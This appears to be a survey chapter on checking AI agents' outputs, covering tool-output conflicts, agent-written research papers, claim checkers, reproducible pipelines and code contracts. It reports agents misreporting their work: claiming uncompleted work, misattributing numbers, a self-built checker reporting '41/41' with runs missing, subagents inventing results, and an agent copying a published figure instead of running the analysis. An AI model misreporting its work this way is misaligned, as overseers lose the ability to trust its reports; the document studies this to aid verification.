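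Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to audit more than 32,000 answers that models trained for tool-integrated reasoning gave to mathematics problems. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with the interpreter's output, and in more than half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

Sometimes the output it rejected was right. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Writing u for x², the squared distance is

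u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The program returned 17. The model had reached 18 in prose, and it answered 18. Errors of this kind, in which the model ignored a correct output, made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for every combination of four models and four sets of problems.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose uses the model's confidence in the program it has just written. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. The confidence score is the geometric mean of the highest probability at each position in the program:

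C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A few doubtful tokens lower the score. For example, three tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.80 give a score of 0.94. If the score is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. Otherwise, the sentence tells the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. This method needs no retraining, and it raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across five sets of problems. Lowering the threshold so far that the models accepted nearly every output made them less accurate.

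The score measures how sure the model was while writing, so a program that confidently answers a misread question also gets a high score. The eight models were open and had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the audit relied on another model's judgement. Stronger models probably ignore their tools less often, judging by Sourati and colleagues' comparison of data-analysis agents.

### When the model accepts a wrong output

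Always believing the interpreter is also risky. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and secretly altered the numbers the code returned. They multiplied or divided the results by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign.

On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and even on problems they could solve without any tool, they did so 33.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. When the alterations were much larger, the models still gave the altered number 24.5% of the time. In transcripts from the wider study, which also covered web search and reports from other agents, models questioned a result, even stating the right value, and then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

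Interpreters rarely corrupt numbers by themselves, but a program with a silent error also gives the agent a wrong number. An agent that copies the revenue figure of 250 from the faulty join accurately reports what its program returned, though the owner still has the wrong revenue.

Requiring a model to reconsider before finishing can help it recover from a wrong tool result. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 31 mathematics problems with calculation tools. Both models answered every graded problem correctly when the tools worked. With one tool result altered, accuracy fell to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. Both returned to 100% when the system made them reconsider before finishing. An optional checking tool helped little because the models seldom called it.

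The problems were easy enough to redo without a tool, and only one result per problem was wrong. In 11 of the 55 runs that required a second look, the model just repeated the same call and received the right number. Rerunning a program that contains a bug would give the same wrong number again.

### Programs that only decorate an answer

A program can run, return a relevant result and still have no influence on the answer. The clearest measurements come from systems that answer questions about images, because it is easy to see whether a tool returned the right part of the image. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained to crop an image when they need to find a small object in it. It used GPT-4o to check whether any of a model's crops contained the object.

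Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop of the right part of the image. For the rest, the model had looked in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues think the models could often guess from clues such as the list of possible answers. They attribute this to training that rewarded correct answers, or tool use alone, without checking what the tool had returned.

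Their own model, CodeV, also earned a reward during training when a tool's output helped to answer the question. The judge that assigned this reward saw the question and the output but not the model's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation could not affect the reward. The share of correct answers with a relevant crop rose, and accuracy did not fall.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes the same habit, which it calls "Calling Without Looking", in tests of six models on five benchmarks. Tools improved the average score, but most of the gain came from a minority of runs in which the model used them well. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared answers with and without tools and found that tool calls more often confirmed an answer the model would have got right anyway than corrected a wrong one. Confirmation has some value, but only if the model would have changed its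 answer had the tool returned a different result.

Code can contribute much more to mathematical reasoning. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that derived a candidate value, √3, from a simple case and then used code to try many other cases. In other solutions, the model planned the method in prose and left long vector calculations to the interpreter. In the counting problem where a program rounded a wrong 75.625 down to 75, the code contributed little, since the model had finished its reasoning before it wrote any code.

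The owner can change the data to check whether the program uses it. If the courier program still reports a 12% fall when it runs on four invented orders, it isn't calculating that figure from the file.

Researchers can also alter the program's output and see whether the agent's answer changes, but the result is harder to interpret. An agent that keeps its answer may be ignoring the program, or it may have noticed that the altered number is wrong. The test is most informative on problems the agent cannot solve without the program.

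### Research papers written by agents

Comparing one number with one output takes seconds, but a research paper may contain more than a hundred numbers from dozens of runs, along with descriptions of what the agent did to get them.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and define what would count as success. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups and submitted a paper with code and logs for each. GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times.

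None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity conditions, which concern whether a reader can trust the work at all. In 90 submissions the paper and code did not match, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

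A submission failed if it missed any one condition. GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions, including its own papers. When a second group of researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in those from open models. The pass rates therefore depend on the judge, but the large differences between agents are probably real.

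Agents often checked their own work badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program. The checker reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. If the agent had built the list from its original plan, the checker would have caught the omission.

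### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed all 540 judgments, four for each submission, condition by condition. Conditions against hard-coded results failed only 1% of the time, so invented data seems to explain few of these failures. Conditions on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and those on whether numbers traced back to recorded outputs failed 38% of the time. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, or ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

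The researchers then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each in the agent's files:

| Finding | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files support the number as described | 158 |
| The number is in the files but belongs to something else | 47 |
| The number is not in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a chosen setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately overrepresented certain kinds of numbers, and after correcting for this the researchers estimate the share at 81%. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

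The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented. An agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or taken it from earlier research.

An automatic search of the agent's files for each number in the paper accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files. The files also hold so many values that when the researchers searched for deliberately wrong numbers, 88% of them matched something by accident. A useful check has to identify the run, data and code that produced each number.

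### How the claim checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that examines each number in a paper in three steps. It uses no language model and gives the same verdict every time.

The check first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It skips the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it.

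It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each matching entry, such as column headings and file names:

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number))

Suppose nine words surround the number, five words label the entry, and four words appear in both. There are ten different words in all, so the score is 4 / (√10 × √9) = 0.42. The best match must score at least 0.12.

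Finally, the checker repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper does not contain. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If the search for any decoy finds an entry that scores as well as the real number's best match, the real number's match could be a coincidence, so the checker doesn't certify the number.

One paper reported 0.8749 as a measure of entropy. The best match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than any decoy. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

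The word comparison provides most of the protection against misattributed numbers, and the decoys guard against chance matches. The checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, compared with the 18.9% it would have certified without decoys.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified in the labelled sample, 78 were correctly sourced (92% precision). However, it certified only about 23% of all the results in the papers, and people judged more than half of the uncertified results to be properly supported. The checker missed some of these because the sentence held so many numbers that the word comparison became weak, and others because the files contained several near-identical entries.

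### Comparing the checker with an AI verifier

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human labellers had seen first, which was the passage from the paper and the three best matches in the files. It labelled each number without access to the rest of the files. These are the shares of labelled results that each method accepted:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
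|---|---|---|
| Search for the number in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Claim checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The checker's 49% overstates the share of supported numbers it finds, because the sample contained extra numbers that it had certified. The corrected share is about a third. The model found nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, and a plausible label next to the right digits was often enough for the model to accept a number.

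The two methods work better together. On the 129 results not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were supported. The checker can settle the numbers it certifies, and the model can help a person decide which of the rest to look at first.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers. They agreed on 45 of the 48 they both labelled, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, only 15 labels stayed the same. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold elsewhere. A certificate shows only that the number came from the stated experiment, which may be faulty.

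In 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% from each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although GPT-6 Astra, acting as the judge, had rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The researchers hypothesize that the judge examined only a few headline numbers in each paper, which Claude Opus 5.5 usually got right.

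They suggest that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from clearly labelled result files. This would prevent most of the misattribution they found, because agents would no longer retype values or pick them from memory. The method depends on a good record of the runs, and it wouldn't stop an agent from choosing the best of many runs, since that number would still come from a real run.

### A supervising agent that checks

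Agents increasingly delegate work to subagents, which run their own experiments and report back in prose. Like the shop owner, the supervising agent then has a summary of work it did not do.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in two cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments, and could assign tasks to subagents. They told the supervising agent to double-check the subagents' work.

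The researchers read the logs and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The supervising agent had caught all five, and none reached the final papers. In one project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. The agents had dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them.

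The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions went well beyond the evidence. One agent had tried a few unsuccessful ways of detecting a change in data and concluded that no method of that kind could work. That conclusion would not follow even if every number it reported matched its runs.

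Two projects are too few to show how reliable such supervision is, and a misreport that both the supervisor and the researchers missed would not be counted. The same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The instruction to double-check may explain some of the difference, but so may the stricter standard in *Into the Unknown*, where one mismatch between paper and code was enough to fail.

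## Reproducible pipelines and what a rerun shows

Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it requires a record of that run, and regenerating the number requires a more complete one. A pipeline is the chain of steps that turns raw data into a result. It is reproducible if a stranger can run the whole chain using only the files and get the same result.

### What to record

The US National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), recommend that researchers share their input data, their methods with all the settings (ideally as code), and details of the operating system, hardware and software libraries. For the shop's courier program, a full record would have six parts:

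| Record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data and its checksum | The order file as the shop exported it | Someone adds late orders and the average moves |
| Code version | An identifier for the exact saved version | The owner reruns a later draft that uses medians |
| Software environment | The versions of Python and pandas | A newer library handles blanks differently |
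| Random seeds | The seed for any random sampling | Each run draws a different sample |
| Order of steps | One script that runs everything | Someone skips the cleaning step |
| Logs | The saved output, with the date | Nobody can tell which run gave 12% |

A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file changes the checksum, so anyone can confirm in a second that they have the right file. A seed is the starting value for the formula that generates a program's random numbers. The courier program would need one if it estimated its uncertainty by resampling the orders.

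Even with a full record, two runs may differ slightly. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum among several processors may add the parts in a different order each time. The National Academies therefore accept agreement within a stated range where exact agreement is unreasonable.

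Some steps can't be repeated exactly, and the National Academies recommend saving the intermediate results for those. This applies to any pipeline that calls a language model. If a model labels which customer reviews complain about late parcels, the record should include the label for each review, because the same model may produce different labels next time and the provider may withdraw the model.

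### Hidden state in notebooks

Many data analysts work in notebooks, documents that mix text with blocks of code called cells. The user can run the cells one at a time and in any order, and the program keeps every variable in memory between them. This memory is hidden state, because the page doesn't show it. Here are three cells that calculate the shop's net revenue:

```python
# Cell 1
revenue = 100 + 50 + 30

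# Cell 2
revenue = revenue - 30

# Cell 3
print(revenue)
```

Running the cells from top to bottom prints 150. If the owner runs the second cell twice, perhaps after correcting a comment in it, the program subtracts the refunds twice and prints 120. The saved notebook then shows 120 beneath code that prints 150 when run in order. The only clue is that the run numbers beside the cells are 1, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

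Deleting a cell can cause similar trouble. If the owner deletes the first cell after running it, the other two still work until the notebook restarts, and then the second crashes. An AI agent that keeps one Python session open while it works can make the same mistakes. The simplest remedy is to restart and run everything in order before reporting a number.

### Containers and workflow managers

Restarting a notebook clears its memory but leaves the same libraries in place, and a stranger's computer may have different ones. A container packages a program together with the software it needs. Docker, a widely used container system, builds one from a short recipe:

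```
FROM python:3.12.4
RUN pip install pandas==2.2.2
COPY orders.csv courier.py /work/
WORKDIR /work
CMD ["python", "courier.py"]
```

The container recipe installs specified versions of Python and pandas, copies in the data and the program, and runs the program. But it doesn't fix the version of NumPy, a library pandas depends on, so someone who builds the container next year may get a newer one. Saving the finished container as well as the recipe avoids this.

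Making containers for old work involves some guessing. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes a system that automatically works out which libraries a notebook needs from the lines that load them, and evaluates it on 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. Those lines usually don't specify the library versions.

A workflow manager handles the order of steps. In Snakemake, which is common in biology, each step lists its inputs, its output and the command that turns one into the other:

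```
rule report:
    input: "clean.csv", "courier.py"
    output: "result.txt"
    shell: "python courier.py clean.csv > result.txt"

rule clean:
    input: "orders.csv", "clean.py"
    output: "clean.csv"
    shell: "python clean.py orders.csv clean.csv"
```

Snakemake works out that `clean` has to run first. If only `courier.py` has changed since the last run, it repeats only the report. Each step runs as a separate program and passes its results on in files, so leftover variables can't affect the next step, though leftover files can. If someone edits `clean.csv` by hand, Snakemake treats it as up to date and uses it, so a proper test starts from a folder that holds only the raw data and the code.

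### Reproducing and replicating

The National Academies distinguish two ways of confirming a study. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. The shop owner would test reproducibility by rerunning the courier program on the same order file. Another shop that switched to the same courier could test replicability with its own orders.

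A result can be reproduced by rerunning the code and still fail to replicate elsewhere. A program that drops undelivered parcels gives the same 12% improvement on every run, but a second shop may find none. A sound finding may also replicate elsewhere after the original code has stopped working.

### How often published code ran

Large-scale reruns went badly before AI agents could do this work. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) describes how Pimentel and collaborators tried to rerun more than 860,000 notebooks from GitHub. About 24% ran to the end, and about 4% reproduced the results saved in the notebook. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a follow-up by the same group raised the share with matching results from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different cell orders. Hidden state therefore accounts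 for some of the failures, though most notebooks did not match in any order tried.

Many notebooks on GitHub are coursework or rough drafts, so these rates may understate how well research code works. But *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) cites a small study of published research that reproduced only 3 of 22 notebooks. The *American Journal of Political Science* has a university rerun every article's analysis before publication. The National Academies report that only 8 of the first 116 articles passed on the first attempt and that each article took about eight hours of work.

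### AI agents that rerun published code

AI agents now do this work well when the code and data are available. *CORE-Bench* (2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers. At the hardest level, an agent receives the code, the data and a short guide, and must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 solved 19% of the hardest tasks.

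By 2026 the benchmark no longer separated the best agents from one another. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading a saved value without running anything. After they repaired the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved all 39 tasks in the new version.

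In one of the failures, broken links to the data left GPT-5.4 with an empty input folder. It searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a figure from a different experiment, a kind of failure graders have to watch for. Agents succeeded more often when they fixed the specific fault in the original program (95.2% of runs) than when they rewrote the program (67.8%).

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long as working with one. The agent needed no help in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. The experiment measured time and had no independent answer key, so it doesn't show whether the reproductions were correct.

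The choice of agent still matters. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents on 54 social science papers, using only results that were identical in three manual runs or that nobody could reproduce because material was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the individual results right and every result right for 78.0% of the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1% and 35.8%. It often failed because it couldn't install a missing package or correct a file path that worked only on the original author's computer.

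### AI agents that rebuild published work

Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild part of the work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the researchers had released code, data and the trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents was among the strongest available.

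In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without access to the original code, and divided the work into 8,316 small requirements. They copied each submission to a fresh machine and ran its main script there to separate real results from numbers typed into the code. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or working towards doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

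PaperBenchX, a successor to *PaperBench*, covers 93 papers. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13.98% of them, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). *PaperBench* gave credit for partial work, while the newer figure counts only complete reproductions, so the low figure doesn't mean that agents have got worse since 2025.

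Agents do better when the surrounding code stays in place. The FrontierCS 2 benchmark removes the code for a paper's main contribution and leaves everything that code depends on, as Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a pass only if it beats the human version on every measure. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original in 28 of 48 cases. An agent can therefore sometimes write a better method than the published one even where it would struggle to regenerate the whole paper.

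Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or the results. The best agent's estimates had the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time, while always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. Using an AI judge, the researchers traced the largest share of mismatches to papers that described their own code incompletely or wrongly, although human reviewers confirmed only two-thirds of the causes the judge assigned. One paper didn't say which number stood for Democrats in the data, though a line of its code would have shown it. One agent assumed 100, and another correctly assumed 200.

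### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a study of government debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported that growth averaged about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP and −0.1% when it was above. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the study to argue for spending cuts.

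Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. As Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) explain in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, the public data didn't show which series, years and methods the study had used. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet, which came very close to the published figures. It also showed how they had arrived at −0.1%:

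| Country | Years with debt above 90% | Growth used in the spreadsheet | Growth over all those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | left out | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 25 | left out | 2.6% |
| Canada | 5 | left out | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | −7.9% | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
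| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The spreadsheet averaged the seven countries it had kept:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 = −0.1

Herndon and colleagues found four causes. The averaging formula covered rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries, including Belgium. Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without explanation. They gave each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. Finally, someone had copied New Zealand's −7.6% as −7.9%.

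Herndon and colleagues weighted each country's growth by its number of years, so that each of the 110 years counted once, and got an average of 2.2%.

The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributes the −0.1% average to "a basic Excel error", but the row error alone would have lowered the average only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Most of the reduction came from the missing years and the equal weighting, which together lowered it to 0.3%. Omitting New Zealand's first four years left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and equal weighting made that one year count for a seventh of the result.

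Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the row error. The weighting is more open to argument because, as Herndon and colleagues acknowledge, 19 consecutive British years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. With all the data included, weighting countries equally gives average growth of 1.9%. Under either weighting, growth was lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP than in the band below, where it was about 3%, but it did not collapse.

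### What a matching rerun proves

Recalculating that spreadsheet would have given −0.1% every time. A match shows that the number came from these data and formulas, but not that the formulas cover the right rows. A rerun is useful for checking an AI system's work because a match rules out an invented output and, on a clean machine, leftover variables.

A match means even less when whoever reruns the code knows what number to expect. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because material was missing, and both agents recognised all of them. When the agents also received the published paper, Claude's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to take the printed result instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. 量子位 points out that a figure matching the paper may also come from a wrong physical model or an unfinished simulation.

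Sharing the files is useful even when rerunning them proves little, because a reader can examine each step and change one choice at a time. This let Herndon and colleagues measure the effect of each fault separately. They received the spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, three years after the study became public, and published their critique eleven days later.

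## Assertions and contracts written into the code

Rerunning a program repeats any mistakes it contains, but an assertion can turn some of them into visible failures. An assertion is a condition written into the code. If the condition is false when the interpreter reaches it, the program stops with an error.

The faulty revenue join printed 250 when net revenue was 150, because order A had two refunds and so appeared in two rows. An assertion after the join prevents this:

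```python
joined = orders.merge(refunds, on="id", how="left")
assert len(joined) == len(orders), f"{len(orders)} orders became {len(joined)} rows"
```

The program now stops with the message "3 orders became 4 rows" and prints no revenue figure. RADAR does something similar from outside the program by comparing an agent's queries with facts about the data. An assertion stays in the program, so it also runs on next month's orders.

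Counting rows catches only errors that change the number of rows. Suppose order A had three refunds of 10, and the program kept only orders that had a refund. The joined table would have three rows, all for order A. The assertion would pass, and the program would print 270. Comparing the money works better:

```python
assert joined["amount"].sum() == orders["amount"].sum()
assert joined["refund"].sum() == refunds["refund"].sum()
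```

The comparison of amounts fails for both faulty joins, since the orders total 180 and the joined tables total 280 and 300. The comparison of refunds catches a refund that disappears because its order number is missing from the order file. With prices in pounds and pence, both comparisons need a small tolerance for rounding.

Python ignores every assertion when started with the `-O` option, so a clean run is evidence that the assertions held only if the log shows that the command that started the program did not include `-O`.

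### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, trace the theory behind such conditions to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who described programs in 1969 with triples of the form

{P} F(x) {Q}

The precondition P defines which inputs the program F accepts. The postcondition Q defines what must be true of F's output when the input satisfies P. Bertrand Meyer brought the idea into everyday software development in 1992 and called the pair a contract.

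A contract helps to locate a fault. A failed precondition means that whoever supplied the input made the mistake, while a failed postcondition means that the mistake is in the program. The shop owner could require, as a precondition, that every order number appear only once in the order file. If that check fails, the owner knows to look at the file.

An invariant is a condition that stays true while the program works. This function, which finds the largest number in a list, has all three kinds of condition:

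```python
def find_max(numbers):
    assert len(numbers) > 0                                     # precondition
    best = numbers[0]
    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]
        seen = numbers[:i + 1]
        assert best in seen and all(best >= n for n in seen)    # invariant
    assert best in numbers and all(best >= n for n in numbers)  # postcondition
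    return best
```

The invariant is that `best` is the largest number read so far. It is true at the start, when the program has read one number, and each pass through the loop keeps it true. When the loop ends, the program has read the whole list, so the postcondition follows. This argument works for a list of any length.

### Correct and complete conditions

A postcondition is correct if it accepts every right result, and complete if it rejects every wrong one. For test oracles, Barr and colleagues call the first property completeness and the second soundness. A condition that is always true is correct but useless, because it also accepts every wrong result.

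Sorting shows how hard it is to be both. The right way to sort the list [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3]. Here is what four possible postconditions do with that answer and four wrong ones:

| Output | Same length as the input | In order | In order, same values | In order, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
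| [3, 3, 1] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 3] | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

All four conditions are correct, but only the last is complete. If the only requirement were that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input removes that loophole, provided the condition also counts repeats.

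A missing precondition, by contrast, can make a correct program seem to fail. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number, which the function's description says is greater than 1 and not prime. A model wrote a postcondition but left out this restriction, and a checking tool reported a bug in a correct program for the input 1. The postcondition was also incomplete, because it tested whether the result divided the number and had no smaller divisors, but not whether it was the largest such factor. For 12, it would accept 2 as well as the right answer, 3.

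### Measuring completeness with planted faults

Researchers can't test a condition on every wrong program, so they use a sample. They make many copies of a working program, put a small fault in each, and count how many the condition catches. Programmers call the faulty copies mutants and the method mutation testing. For example, changing `>` to `<` in `find_max` makes the function return the smallest number. The full postcondition would catch this fault, but one that requires only that the result be in the list would miss it.

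Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, applied this to 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. Some faults came from fixed rules, such as returning nothing or altering a comparison, and a model wrote others by changing one line. The researchers kept only the faults that made a project's own tests fail, which left about 24 per function. They then scored each set of conditions as follows:

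correct = the original function meets every condition in all its tests

complete = correct, and every faulty copy breaks at least one condition

Missing a single planted fault makes a set of conditions incomplete. The choice of faults mattered little, since randomly removing half of the model-written ones changed average scores by less than 4%. But planted faults are small changes to a program that already does the right job. A set of conditions can catch all of them and still describe the wrong job if its writer misread the request.

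### How well models write conditions

In a task they call NL2Contract, Richter and Wehrheim gave three models short descriptions of 164 small Python functions and asked for preconditions and postconditions. They also tried an older prompt that asks only for postconditions. With that prompt, 86.6% of GPT-5's postconditions passed the functions' ordinary tests, but only 13.0% held up when the tool CrossHair spent up to a minute searching for inputs that broke them. Most failures came from inputs the functions were never meant to handle. When the prompt also asked for preconditions, 81.1% of GPT-5's contracts held up.

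These contracts were much better at accepting the correct program than at rejecting wrong ones. The tests used a median of 55 faulty versions per function. Of GPT-5's contracts that accepted the correct program, 29.9% let CrossHair catch every faulty version.

Zhang and Zhai's functions come from real software and average 30 lines. They asked five models for postconditions, and the two best did as follows:

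| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |

Claude wrote more conditions that the correct program met, but GPT-5's conditions caught more faults. The researchers read 50 incorrect sets of conditions and attributed 54% to misuse of the contract language and another 34% to demands for behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation mentioned. A short guide to the language raised Claude's share of correct sets to 81.4%, but its share of complete sets only to 28.3%.

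In a sample of 50 faults that correct conditions failed to catch, 78% were missed because the conditions put too few limits on the returned value. They checked only its type, a rough range or a special case. A similar condition for the shop, that net revenue must be a positive number, would accept the incorrect value 250.

In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to write specifications, each made up of a precondition and a postcondition, for 189 short tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The researchers compared each specification with one that people had written and checked. They made the comparison by proof where possible and otherwise by tests with right and wrong outputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks. Models had more trouble with postconditions than with preconditions.

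A precondition can still be off by one. One VERINA task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. If a model writes "less than the length minus 1", the contract rules out removing the last item. If it writes "less than the length plus 1", the contract allows a position that doesn't exist.

Models did far better when they had the code, a checker's error messages and good tests. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the contracts, invariants and proof hints from 110 short programs and asked models to restore them. The programs were in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that the code meets its contract. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within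 eight attempts. The two programs they failed on needed several supporting proofs.

The tests also checked the contracts. When Dafny verifies a test, it uses the function's contract and ignores its code. One function returns the position of a value in a list, or −1 if the value is absent. A model's contract for it didn't rule out −5, so Dafny couldn't prove that the tests would pass, and the model had to strengthen the contract. Of the 110 final contracts, 106 were logically equivalent to the experts' contracts.

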